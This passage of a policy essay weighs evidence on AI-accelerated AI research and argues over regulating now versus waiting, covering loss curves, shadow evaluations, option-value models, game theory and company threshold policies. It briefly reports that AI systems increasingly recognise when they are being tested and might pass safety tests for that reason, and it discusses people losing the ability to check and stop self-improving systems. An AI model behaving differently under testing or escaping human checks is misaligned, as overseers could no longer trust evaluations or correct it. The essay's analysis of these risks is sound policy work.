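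In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate about the central estimate but didn't reveal how close to two the company thought it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

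Outsiders also see new models late. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, with the release of a model called Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. The company's unreleased models make that conclusion much harder to defend.

### Why the measures disagree

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The model gives each possible next word fragment a probability, p. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln p for the fragments that actually come next in text not used in training, so a lower loss means better predictions. If a model always gave the right fragment a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69. Its perplexity, which is e raised to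 the power of the loss, would be 2, meaning that its predictions were as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely options.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this figure is central to understanding AI progress, because most other techniques draw on abilities that a model acquires in pretraining. He released the results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, the annual decline in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

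Much of this apparently dramatic acceleration may come from OpenAI catching up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If that is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. If AI's help with research is the main cause, the rapid fall should continue or get faster. Too few models have been released since February to tell which explanation is right.

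Anthropic's figures provide some support for the catch-up explanation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve in December. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), a Swedish report on METR's work, says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The two companies tested their models on different text, so the curves aren't directly comparable. Estimates of OpenAI's acceleration also range from fourfold to tenfold, depending on how the trend lines are drawn.

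Neither the Epoch index nor a similar one that METR maintains changed direction when OpenAI's loss did. Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns later, including from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to reason at length before it answers. In a preliminary note, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more, and that test scores reflect this skill while loss does not. A company can therefore improve its models' test scores with little change in loss, or reduce loss sharply without an equally sharp change in scores.

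The Epoch index had already sped up once, before AI did much AI research. Epoch AI estimates that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when models trained to reason at length arrived. The increase was about as large as the one METR found at Anthropic two years later, but a new training method developed by people probably caused it. Anyone who treated acceleration as proof of self-improvement would therefore have been wrong in 2024.

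Epoch AI also reports that the best score on the index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. This is consistent with METR's finding of exponential growth in task length. If task length doubled with every 5 points on the index, for example, a steady rise in the score would correspond to exponential growth in task length. Both trends may overstate general progress. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several measures and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, which companies had deliberately targeted and where a computer can check the answers.

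### How much of the research AI does

A government might prefer to measure automation directly, by tracking how much AI research is now done by AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of its research and development led by AI had risen from 1% to 26% in the five months to August. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which AI leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

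Two data points are a weak basis for such a forecast because many curves pass through both. If the share keeps rising by five percentage points a month, it will reach 100% in about November 2027. If it had kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would have reached 100% in October 2026, which did not happen. An S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as it approaches 100%, would pass 90% around the beginning of 2027. All three projections assume that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work AI has already taken on. Amdahl's law implies that even a small share of work not handed over can limit the speed of the whole process.

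Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much AI contributes to its progress. In October 2026 *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article in Decrypt, reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might account for much of each year's progress while only keeping the overall pace from falling. But the October account deserves more weight as evidence about the pace, because it came with figures.

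Tests of AI working alone show less impressive results than the companies' figures. In the experiment that Salvaggio cites, by a team that includes the Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, researchers took questions from their own unpublished papers and graded AI agents' attempts at them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the team's paper, calls this method shadow evaluation. The two questions were how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a certain type of neural network. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing for each paper.

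The agents ran hundreds of experiments and completed all the engineering without help. They also noticed when they had made something up, and they did not cheat. But they settled on a hypothesis too early, reviewed their own work too generously, and left much of their time and computing budget unused. The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

This experiment covered only two papers and used a model that newer ones have since surpassed. Some researchers thought that tighter instructions would have fixed part of the problem. The graders had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them stricter. But EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports on a larger study that supports the same conclusion. Researchers assessed 135 papers by nine AI agents and found integrity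 problems in 114. None of the 135 met all the standards that scientists had set.

These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic. Inside a laboratory, people choose suitable tasks for AI and discard its bad ideas, so an agent that does the engineering well can save them a lot of time. In a shadow evaluation nobody discards the bad ideas, and one poor choice on the first day can waste the remaining five days. The companies' figures are therefore better evidence than the shadow evaluations of how fast AI is improving now, but worse evidence of how far it is from doing research without people.

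### Four pictures of automation

People who accept all of this evidence can still disagree about where it leads. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to discuss the automation of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works. It describes four of these pictures, each of which implies what evidence would count against it.

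| Picture | How automation proceeds | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of the work, and its boost to productivity rises from perhaps 20% to a thousandfold. People end up doing almost nothing. | AI takes over more of the work, but the pace of progress stops rising. |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share of the work, but each advance is harder than the last and capabilities level off early. | The pace keeps rising even though the supply of computing power grows no faster than before. |
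| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and the ones it can't do hold back the rest. | AI takes over the very tasks that people had named as the obstacle. |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do. | The list of tasks left to people gets shorter, and nothing new appears on it. |

Toner and colleagues found that people who expect rapid progress and people who expect a plateau can both explain away contrary data. For example, AI models at the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while an enthusiast could blame the software that connected the model to the computer and expect a quick fix. If AI takes over more research tasks, the enthusiast sees a feedback loop getting stronger. The sceptic replies that these tasks were the easiest to describe and check, so rapid progress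 on them only brings the next obstacle closer.

Both sides can also explain away the evidence from late 2026. A sceptic can point out that METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks, and an enthusiast can point out that the shadow evaluations used an old model. Both points are correct, but with objections like these neither side ever has to change its mind, unless it says in advance what result would count against its view.

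The most useful thing to measure would be how well AI does the tasks that sceptics expect it to master last. For example, researchers could repeat the shadow evaluations every six months with current models and many more papers. Beforehand, sceptics would say what acceptance rate would change their minds, and enthusiasts would say by what date they expected it. If the original authors began to accept most of the papers, the Amdahl picture would lose its best candidate for a lasting obstacle. If acceptance stayed near zero while time horizons grew another tenfold, the explosion picture would be much harder to defend. Neither result would show whether AI research runs short of computing power later. To find that out, researchers would have to track how much software improves for each extra unit of research effort.

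The evidence might still arrive too late to be much use. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder of tasks, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, having ideas and setting a research strategy. Data on the top steps may appear only shortly before full automation, and when they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two. They suggest watching how quickly AI masters the lower steps, but this works only if the upper ones are not much harder.

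The report proposes three groups of indicators. Tests of broad abilities, such as completing long tasks, may give early warning but don't measure automation itself. Benchmarks of AI research skills are easier to repeat and compare, but they leave out much of what makes real work difficult. Information from inside companies reflects real work but tends to arrive late. This includes how companies divide their spending between people and AI, which jobs they stop hiring for, and how large a task they hand to an AI.

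Toner and colleagues rate three indicators as both especially valuable and fairly easy to collect: performance on long tasks, measurements of how fast training methods improve, and the impressions of AI researchers. METR already publicly tracks performance on long tasks. Measurements of training methods exist mainly inside companies, and researchers' impressions have the same weaknesses as the staff surveys. Toner and colleagues consider three other indicators just as valuable but harder to collect: how well AI handles "messy" tasks that have vague instructions and no clear test of success, how well it learns new facts and skills as it works, and the size and complexity of the tasks companies give it.

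Almost all the information from inside companies comes from voluntary disclosure. Toner and colleagues say it is patchy because collecting it costs money, some of it would help competitors, and companies may prefer to publish what supports the story they tell investors. Legal requirements could fill some gaps, but officials at the workshop warned that companies might then let their lawyers decide what to share and become less open in informal conversations.

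The gap may widen if companies keep their best models to themselves. Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to do this increasingly with systems that are good at coding or AI research, mainly because releasing such a system helps competitors and uses scarce computing power. How far outside observers fall behind depends on the speed of progress. If a company releases each model six months after it starts using it internally, and time horizons double every seven months, its internal model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as its public model can. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the internal model can handle tasks more than three times as long.

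## Whether unpredictability is a reason to regulate now or to wait

A government has to decide whether to make rules even when it sees the strongest models months late and can't tell whether progress is about to speed up or level off. People draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. CSET concluded from its workshop that automated AI research could bring "major strategic surprise", and that preparations should start now even though experts disagree about how likely such a surprise is. In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not restrict AI based on estimates of extinction risk, because those estimates are too unreliable.

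Unpredictability can't by itself support both regulating now and waiting. Each side also relies on a view about whether regulating too early or too late would be easier to correct, and about whether better evidence will arrive in time to use.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The technology policy scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. Once they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Oil companies, for example, began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, when an alternative would have been fairly cheap. By the time most governments accepted that lead was harming children, refineries and engines depended on it, and the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars only in 2021.

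Collingridge, a follower of Popper, had little hope that better forecasts would resolve the dilemma. He thought it more promising to keep technologies easy to change once their faults became clear.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this problem for AI, the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may be ineffective and hard to remove, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report gives an example of each risk. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but developers have since made models more capable by letting them compute for longer when they answer, which such a threshold doesn't count. In the example of the risk of waiting, researchers trained models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely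 to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Benchmark scores stayed about the same, so anyone relying on those tests would have missed the problem until people were using the models.

Self-improvement may make the dilemma worse than Collingridge described. In his version, regulators who wait at least learn more about the technology. But if developers replace their models every few months, a careful study of one model may come out when most people are using a model two generations newer. The study's findings would still be useful, but less so with each new model.

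Meanwhile, AI is getting harder to remove. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that it is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. Bengio and colleagues add that one fault can spread widely because many sectors rely on the same few models, and that fixing a model already in use disrupts the services that depend on it.

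*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that compares past cases, lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest to manage. That is a fair description of AI in general use. Governments have had less trouble with risks created by the research itself than with risks from later products. Self-improvement inside a few laboratories is closer to the easier kind, at least until the resulting models spread.

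### What waiting is worth

Economists have a way to put a value on waiting. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when one choice is irreversible and people expect to learn more, keeping the other choice open has extra value, called option value.

Suppose a dam would be worth 10 to a country but would flood a valley that is equally likely to prove worth nothing or 16. On average the valley is worth 8, so building now gains 2. If the government waits a year, it loses 1 from the dam's late start but learns what the valley is worth, and builds only if the valley is worth nothing. That plan gains 9 half the time, or 4.5 on average. Waiting gains 2.5 more than building now because the government can learn the valley's value before it decides.

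Uncertainty is a reason to prefer the choice that is easier to undo. People who want to regulate AI now and people who want to wait both think this supports them. Those who want to regulate now point out that a parliament can repeal a law, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. Those who want to wait point out that a law creates an agency to run it and companies that profit from it, and both will resist repeal.

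A simple example shows how much depends on these details. Suppose a rule that costs 10 would fully prevent a harm of 100, and there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. Let q be the chance that the government learns whether the danger is real in time to act.

- **Acting now** costs 10, whether or not the danger is real.
- **Waiting** has two possible outcomes. If the truth arrives in time, the government adopts the rule only if the danger is real, for an average cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2. If it doesn't, the average cost is 0.2 × 100 = 20. Overall, waiting costs 2q + 20(1 − q), or 20 − 18q.

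Waiting is cheaper only if q is above 10/18, or about 0.56. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Waiting is cheaper if q is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 10 | 20 − 18q | 0.56 |
| If the danger proves unreal, repealing the early rule saves 7 | 10 − 5.6q | 20 − 18q | 0.81 |
| An early rule entrenches itself and costs 16 in all | 16 | 20 − 18q | 0.22 |
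| The rule also delays benefits worth 6, whenever it starts | 16 | 20 − 16.8q | 0.24 |
| The technology entrenches itself, so a late rule costs 40 | 10 | 20 − 12q | 0.83 |

The danger is equally likely and equally bad in all five rows. Two officials who agree completely about AI could therefore disagree about whether to wait, because only one of them trusts parliaments to repeal bad laws.

The example leaves out that rules can affect q. A ban on a line of research also stops people learning from it, whereas a rule requiring companies to report their results helps people learn sooner and is usually easy to repeal.

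### Whether the truth will arrive in time

The value of q depends on three steps. Someone must produce clear evidence, it must come early enough, and the government must act on it before the harm occurs. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before, q is 0.8³, or about 0.51, so waiting is slightly worse in the basic example even under fairly optimistic assumptions.

The first step is doubtful because people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau can both explain away new data. CSET also warns that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. The second step gets harder as the time between AI generations shrinks. The third depends on how fast governments act, and major legislation typically takes years.

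Governments have more control over the third step than over the other two. If a rule agreed in advance raised the chance of that step from 80% to 95%, q would rise to about 0.61, and waiting would become the better choice. A government can therefore reasonably wait longer if it has prepared.

### The case against restricting on a guess

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the 20% estimate. They consider three ways to estimate a probability. You can count how often something has happened before, but AI has never wiped anyone out. You can calculate it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but no such theory of AI exists. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster who does well on ordinary questions can also estimate the chance of a unique catastrophe.

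Whether to regulate now or wait can depend on whose forecast a government uses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, and the median generalist put it at about 0.38%. Suppose a rule costs 10 and would prevent a harm of 1,000. At 3%, the expected harm is 30, and waiting has the lower expected cost only if q, the chance of learning the truth in time to act, is above about 0.67. At 0.38%, the expected harm is only 3.8, so waiting has the lower expected cost even if the truth never arrives in time. Both groups' forecasts have also been badly wrong about AI progress, because they expected AI to take much longer than it did to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

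This is a strong argument against treating such figures as measurements, but a weaker one for doing nothing, because doing nothing also relies on an estimate. In the basic example, a government that expects to learn nothing in time and still adopts no rule is acting as if the chance of danger were below 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that adopting a rule and not adopting one aren't symmetrical, since a state that restricts what people do owes them a reason they could accept. That reply is stronger against a broad ban than against a requirement to disclose test results.

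They also favour policies that would help whatever the true probability is. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A resilient hospital, for example, has patched its software and can keep working if a system goes down. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that controlling a few developers will be enough.

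Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously enough to measure progress towards it, and they criticise people who treat present institutions as fixed. For instance, if clinical trials would delay an AI-designed drug, they want to ask whether trials could be faster. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the present becomes a goal in itself.

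Resilience fits the option-value argument well because it reduces the harm from a late discovery. Suppose that in the basic example a government spends 2 on measures that would halve the harm from 100 to 50, and then waits. The average cost is 12 − 8q. This is lower than the cost of either an immediate rule or waiting without protection when q is between 0.25 and 0.8. Below that range the immediate rule costs least, and above it waiting without protection does.

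Several layers of protection can work far better than one. Bengio and colleagues compare this "defence-in-depth" to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection. If three safeguards each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.8% get through when the safeguards are independent, but up to 20% might when all three rely on the same AI model and fail together. Resilience also helps much less against a disaster that nobody can recover from, which is the kind many people worry about most with self-improving AI.

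### Going slowly while learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2023 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how fast to adopt a technology that raises productivity but might also cause a disaster. Some industries that adopt it cannot switch back. People become more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster. In the model, the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

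Their most surprising result is that a more powerful technology can justify slower adoption. If the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a faster-improving technology puts more at stake before people know whether it is safe. Without regulation, companies would adopt it too fast whenever other people bear part of the damage.

Confidence that a technology is safe can grow quickly if no accidents occur. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous one would have a 50% chance of causing a visible accident in any given year. After three years without an accident, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 3%. A government could then reasonably relax its rules.

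Gradual adoption works well for a technology that stays roughly the same. Three years of using a medical chatbot without problems are decent evidence about that chatbot, but not about a successor that can run a laboratory. Gradual adoption also assumes that people can learn enough from limited use. If some faults appear only when millions of people use a system, limiting its use delays their discovery. The argument for gradual adoption is therefore better for deciding how fast hospitals or banks should adopt existing AI than for deciding whether an AI laboratory should let AI build its next model.

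### What delay costs

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that delay is harmful. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares launching one to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

Suppose people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

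(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

The 97% applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it is longer if the initial risk is high and safety improves slowly. The best time to pause is after a system is ready but before its full release, because researchers can then study the actual system. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks or months of the pause, and advises developing the system quickly, then slowing down before full release.

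The model probably overstates the harm of a short pause. In it, everyone has the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year, so with a starting risk of 20%, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk to about 18%. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly one person in 130. At that rate, reducing the risk to about 19.4% would be enough. This weakens the case against waiting for decades much less, since death rates rise as people age.

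A bigger limitation is that Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. If future generations count too, extinction is a vastly greater loss and a few years' delay is a relatively small one. Bostrom acknowledges this and cites his earlier work showing that, on that view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's new paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

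Bostrom also allows for learning during the pause. In one version of his model, the initial chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, averaging 50%. The system fails a safety test with a probability equal to its true risk. One pass lowers the average estimate to about 20%, and a second to about 12%, even if nobody has made the system safer. The best plan is therefore to launch sooner if tests go well and later if they don't, rather than fix a date. But Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a dangerous system can pass for that reason, a pass is much weaker evidence than Bostrom's model assumes.

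Bostrom also warns that pauses can backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. One that exempts national security could push AI work into the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, progress may be explosive when it ends. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these outcomes are. They count more against a long general halt than against a few months' delay by one laboratory.

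### A step that nobody could take back

People who expect an intelligence explosion to be irreversible reply that if humans lose control of systems that can design better ones, no later government will be able to correct the mistake. If the harm in the basic example rises from 100 to 10,000, waiting has the lower expected loss only if q, the probability of learning the truth in time, is above 0.996, and nobody can be that sure.

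Fully automated safety research wouldn't let people reverse course later if, as Conitzer argues, building the automated researcher is the last safety work they do. The only exception he sees is an AI that could simulate people faithfully enough for the simulations to count as further human input, which is not possible now.

The usual objection is that if the possible loss is large enough, this argument would justify almost any rule, even a very foolish one, to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of it. Bostrom's point about deaths adds to the difficulty, because deaths during a delay are permanent too. When both choices involve permanent losses, option value alone doesn't favour either.

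But the loss need not become irreversible as soon as AI starts helping with research. While people check what the systems do and can still stop them, a laboratory can reverse course and lose only some work. The danger of a permanent mistake is greatest when people give up the ability to check and stop the systems. The irreversibility argument therefore supports an early rule about that step, such as a ban on letting an AI train and release its successor without human approval, much more strongly than it supports early rules for AI in general. Such a rule would also be less of a burden, because most users of AI would never notice it.

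### When a rival faces the same choice

A laboratory or country that holds back may worry that a rival won't. People often describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer uses a small game to test whether this description is right.

Each of two players either starts recursive self-improvement or doesn't. Starting brings that player a benefit of 1. Each process that someone starts also does expected damage d to both players. If the damage adds up, one player's results are:

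| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You start | 1 − 2d | 1 − d |
| You hold back | −d | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, starting changes your result by 1 − d, so you should start if d is below 1 and hold back if it is above 1. Both players starting is worse for everyone than neither starting if 1 − 2d is negative, which means d above ½. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if d is between ½ and 1. Conitzer works through three values:

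- With d at ¼, both players start and each gains ½. There is no dilemma, because the benefits outweigh the risks.
- With d at ¾, both start and each loses ½, although they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- With d at 1½, starting hurts you more than it helps you, so neither player should start even if the other does.

Most people at the safety event Conitzer attended thought the risk was even higher than in the last case. Anyone who believes that and starts anyway can't use the prisoner's dilemma as an excuse.

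The result changes if the damage doesn't add up. Perhaps self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, so a second process adds no risk. With d at 1½, you lose ½ if you start, whatever the rival does. If you hold back, you lose nothing when the rival also holds back but 1½ when the rival starts. This makes the game a stag hunt. Both players holding back is stable, but so is both starting, because once your rival has started, starting too gets you the benefits and adds no risk.

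Conitzer compares AI companies pursuing self-improvement to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and if one lights them, the other gains nothing by abstaining. It seems mad for both to light candles, and Conitzer's best explanation is that people drift into it. The neighbours have always lit tiny candles safely, and they carry on as usual when the shops start selling only huge ones. AI companies may likewise expect each other to press on with self-improvement because they have always pressed on with everything else.

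An agreement to hold back needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking it. In a stag hunt, each side wants to hold back if it is confident that the other will. In Conitzer's version, it must think the chance of that is greater than 1/d, which is two-thirds when d is 1½ and one-third when d is 3. The more dangerous both sides think self-improvement is, the higher d is and the less they need to trust each other. Inspections that show what a rival is doing could then be enough, without any threat of punishment.

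Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when d is between ⅔ and 1, and a stag hunt when d is between 1 and 2. When d is above 2, holding back is best whatever the rival does. A government that wants its rivals to hold back might therefore gain more by convincing them that the danger is real than by threatening them, but it can't convince them if the evidence is as ambiguous as it is now.

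Real races also have more than two players and more than one move. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which examines whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, lists both as limits of its two-player model. It also notes that a player who loses the race might still build its own system. The number of players matters a great deal in a stag hunt. If d is 1½, holding back makes sense only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that all your rivals will hold back too. A single rival who is 90% likely to hold back meets that threshold. With five such rivals, deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back falls to about 59%, which is too low.

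## Rules that take effect when an indicator is crossed

A conditional rule is one that people agree on in advance and that takes effect only when a stated indicator crosses a stated level. A laboratory that won't hold back now, because it doubts that all its rivals would, might still promise to hold back later if the danger grows and its rivals make the same promise. They can write such a rule without first agreeing on when the danger will arrive.

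Suppose a government wants inspectors inside AI laboratories once AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 200 hours. In November 2026, the best public models could complete tasks of about 27 hours. If that figure keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 200 hours in autumn 2027, but if growth slows to the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it will do so in summer 2028. A law that sent in inspectors on 1 January 2028 would be about three months late in the first case and nearly seven months early in the second, while a law that took effect when models reached 200 hours would be on time in both.

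Conditional rules also make compromise easier. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that people disagree about slowing AI partly because they disagree about how much automation is possible. Someone who expects AI progress to plateau gives up little by accepting a rule that would apply only if progress exploded.

A rule that takes effect when an indicator is crossed needs four things, and for AI all four are in doubt. Like a flood warning, it fails if any one is missing. The indicator must give notice before the danger arrives, as a river gauge does when it is far enough upstream of a town. Someone must be monitoring it. The response must be agreed in advance, such as which streets to clear. And there must be enough time to carry it out, so that people can leave before the water arrives.

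### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Three leading AI companies have conditional rules about AI research. The table summarises OpenAI's April 2025 version, Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Company | What it watches for | What it plans to do then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | At a lower level, AI that helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. At a higher level, AI that can do all the research. | Tighten security at the lower level. At the higher level, halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. |
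| Google DeepMind | AI that has made progress much faster than in the past, or that can do the work of any Google team improving AI at about the same cost. | Protect the model better against theft, and review its safety before large-scale use, even inside the company. |
| Anthropic | AI that could replace all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the model's behaviour more deeply, and publish reports that outsiders review. |

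OpenAI's higher level has a leading sign and a lagging one. The leading sign is an agent that does research better than human scientists. The lagging sign is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would make as much progress as it would in 15 months at its 2024 pace before it saw the lagging sign. The leading sign should come sooner, but people could argue for months about whether an agent does better research than human scientists.

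Anthropic defines doubled progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. In its example, a company normally gets three times as much computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. Doubled progress would be an 81-fold gain in a year (nine times nine). The indicator is crossed only if the pace is double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest it has sustained without such help. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. These conditions make a false alarm less likely, but checking them takes time and judgement. Anthropic accepts that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder steps.

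Each company writes its own rule, reads its own indicator and decides how to respond, so it can also change the rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a list of plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and a list of more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

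An Anthropic employee argues in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the earlier promise was less binding than it looked, because the company could always revise the policy. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic has made some other commitments that apply only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are meeting the same standards. Such a promise makes sense in a stag hunt, but it has no effect until someone can verify what the others are doing.

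### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) traces how the company's account changed over three versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. It based the 10 November statement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

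The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the earlier statement is about a single model, while the later one is about where the company expects its research to go.

Anthropic's policy allows this because the threshold applies should the company "observe or expect" a doubling. The wording makes sense because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a rule based only on benchmark results would take effect late. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers at both organisations who considered the question leaned towards thinking it had not. If it had, almost four months passed before the company said so, which is long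 enough for the length of task that AI can complete to double.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check a company's expectations. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it did not let METR publish its forecasts. Because no one can check, a company could also avoid crossing a threshold by lowering its expectations. In February, Anthropic (2026) had already written in its policy's change log that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A regulator could reduce this problem by having companies submit confidential forecasts before each large training run, then comparing them with the results over a few rounds to learn which companies' forecasts to trust.

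Anthropic's response to the threshold is also less definite than the decision that it has been met. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at this threshold the company commits itself to pursuing goals in a separate safety roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

### Pacing as an if-then rule

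In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research. IFP objects that the word could cover many different policies, and proposes a definition in two steps:

1. Specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them after careful analysis.
2. If a company crosses a threshold, give it incentives to move people and computing power from that research into spreading existing AI more widely or into making further automation safer.

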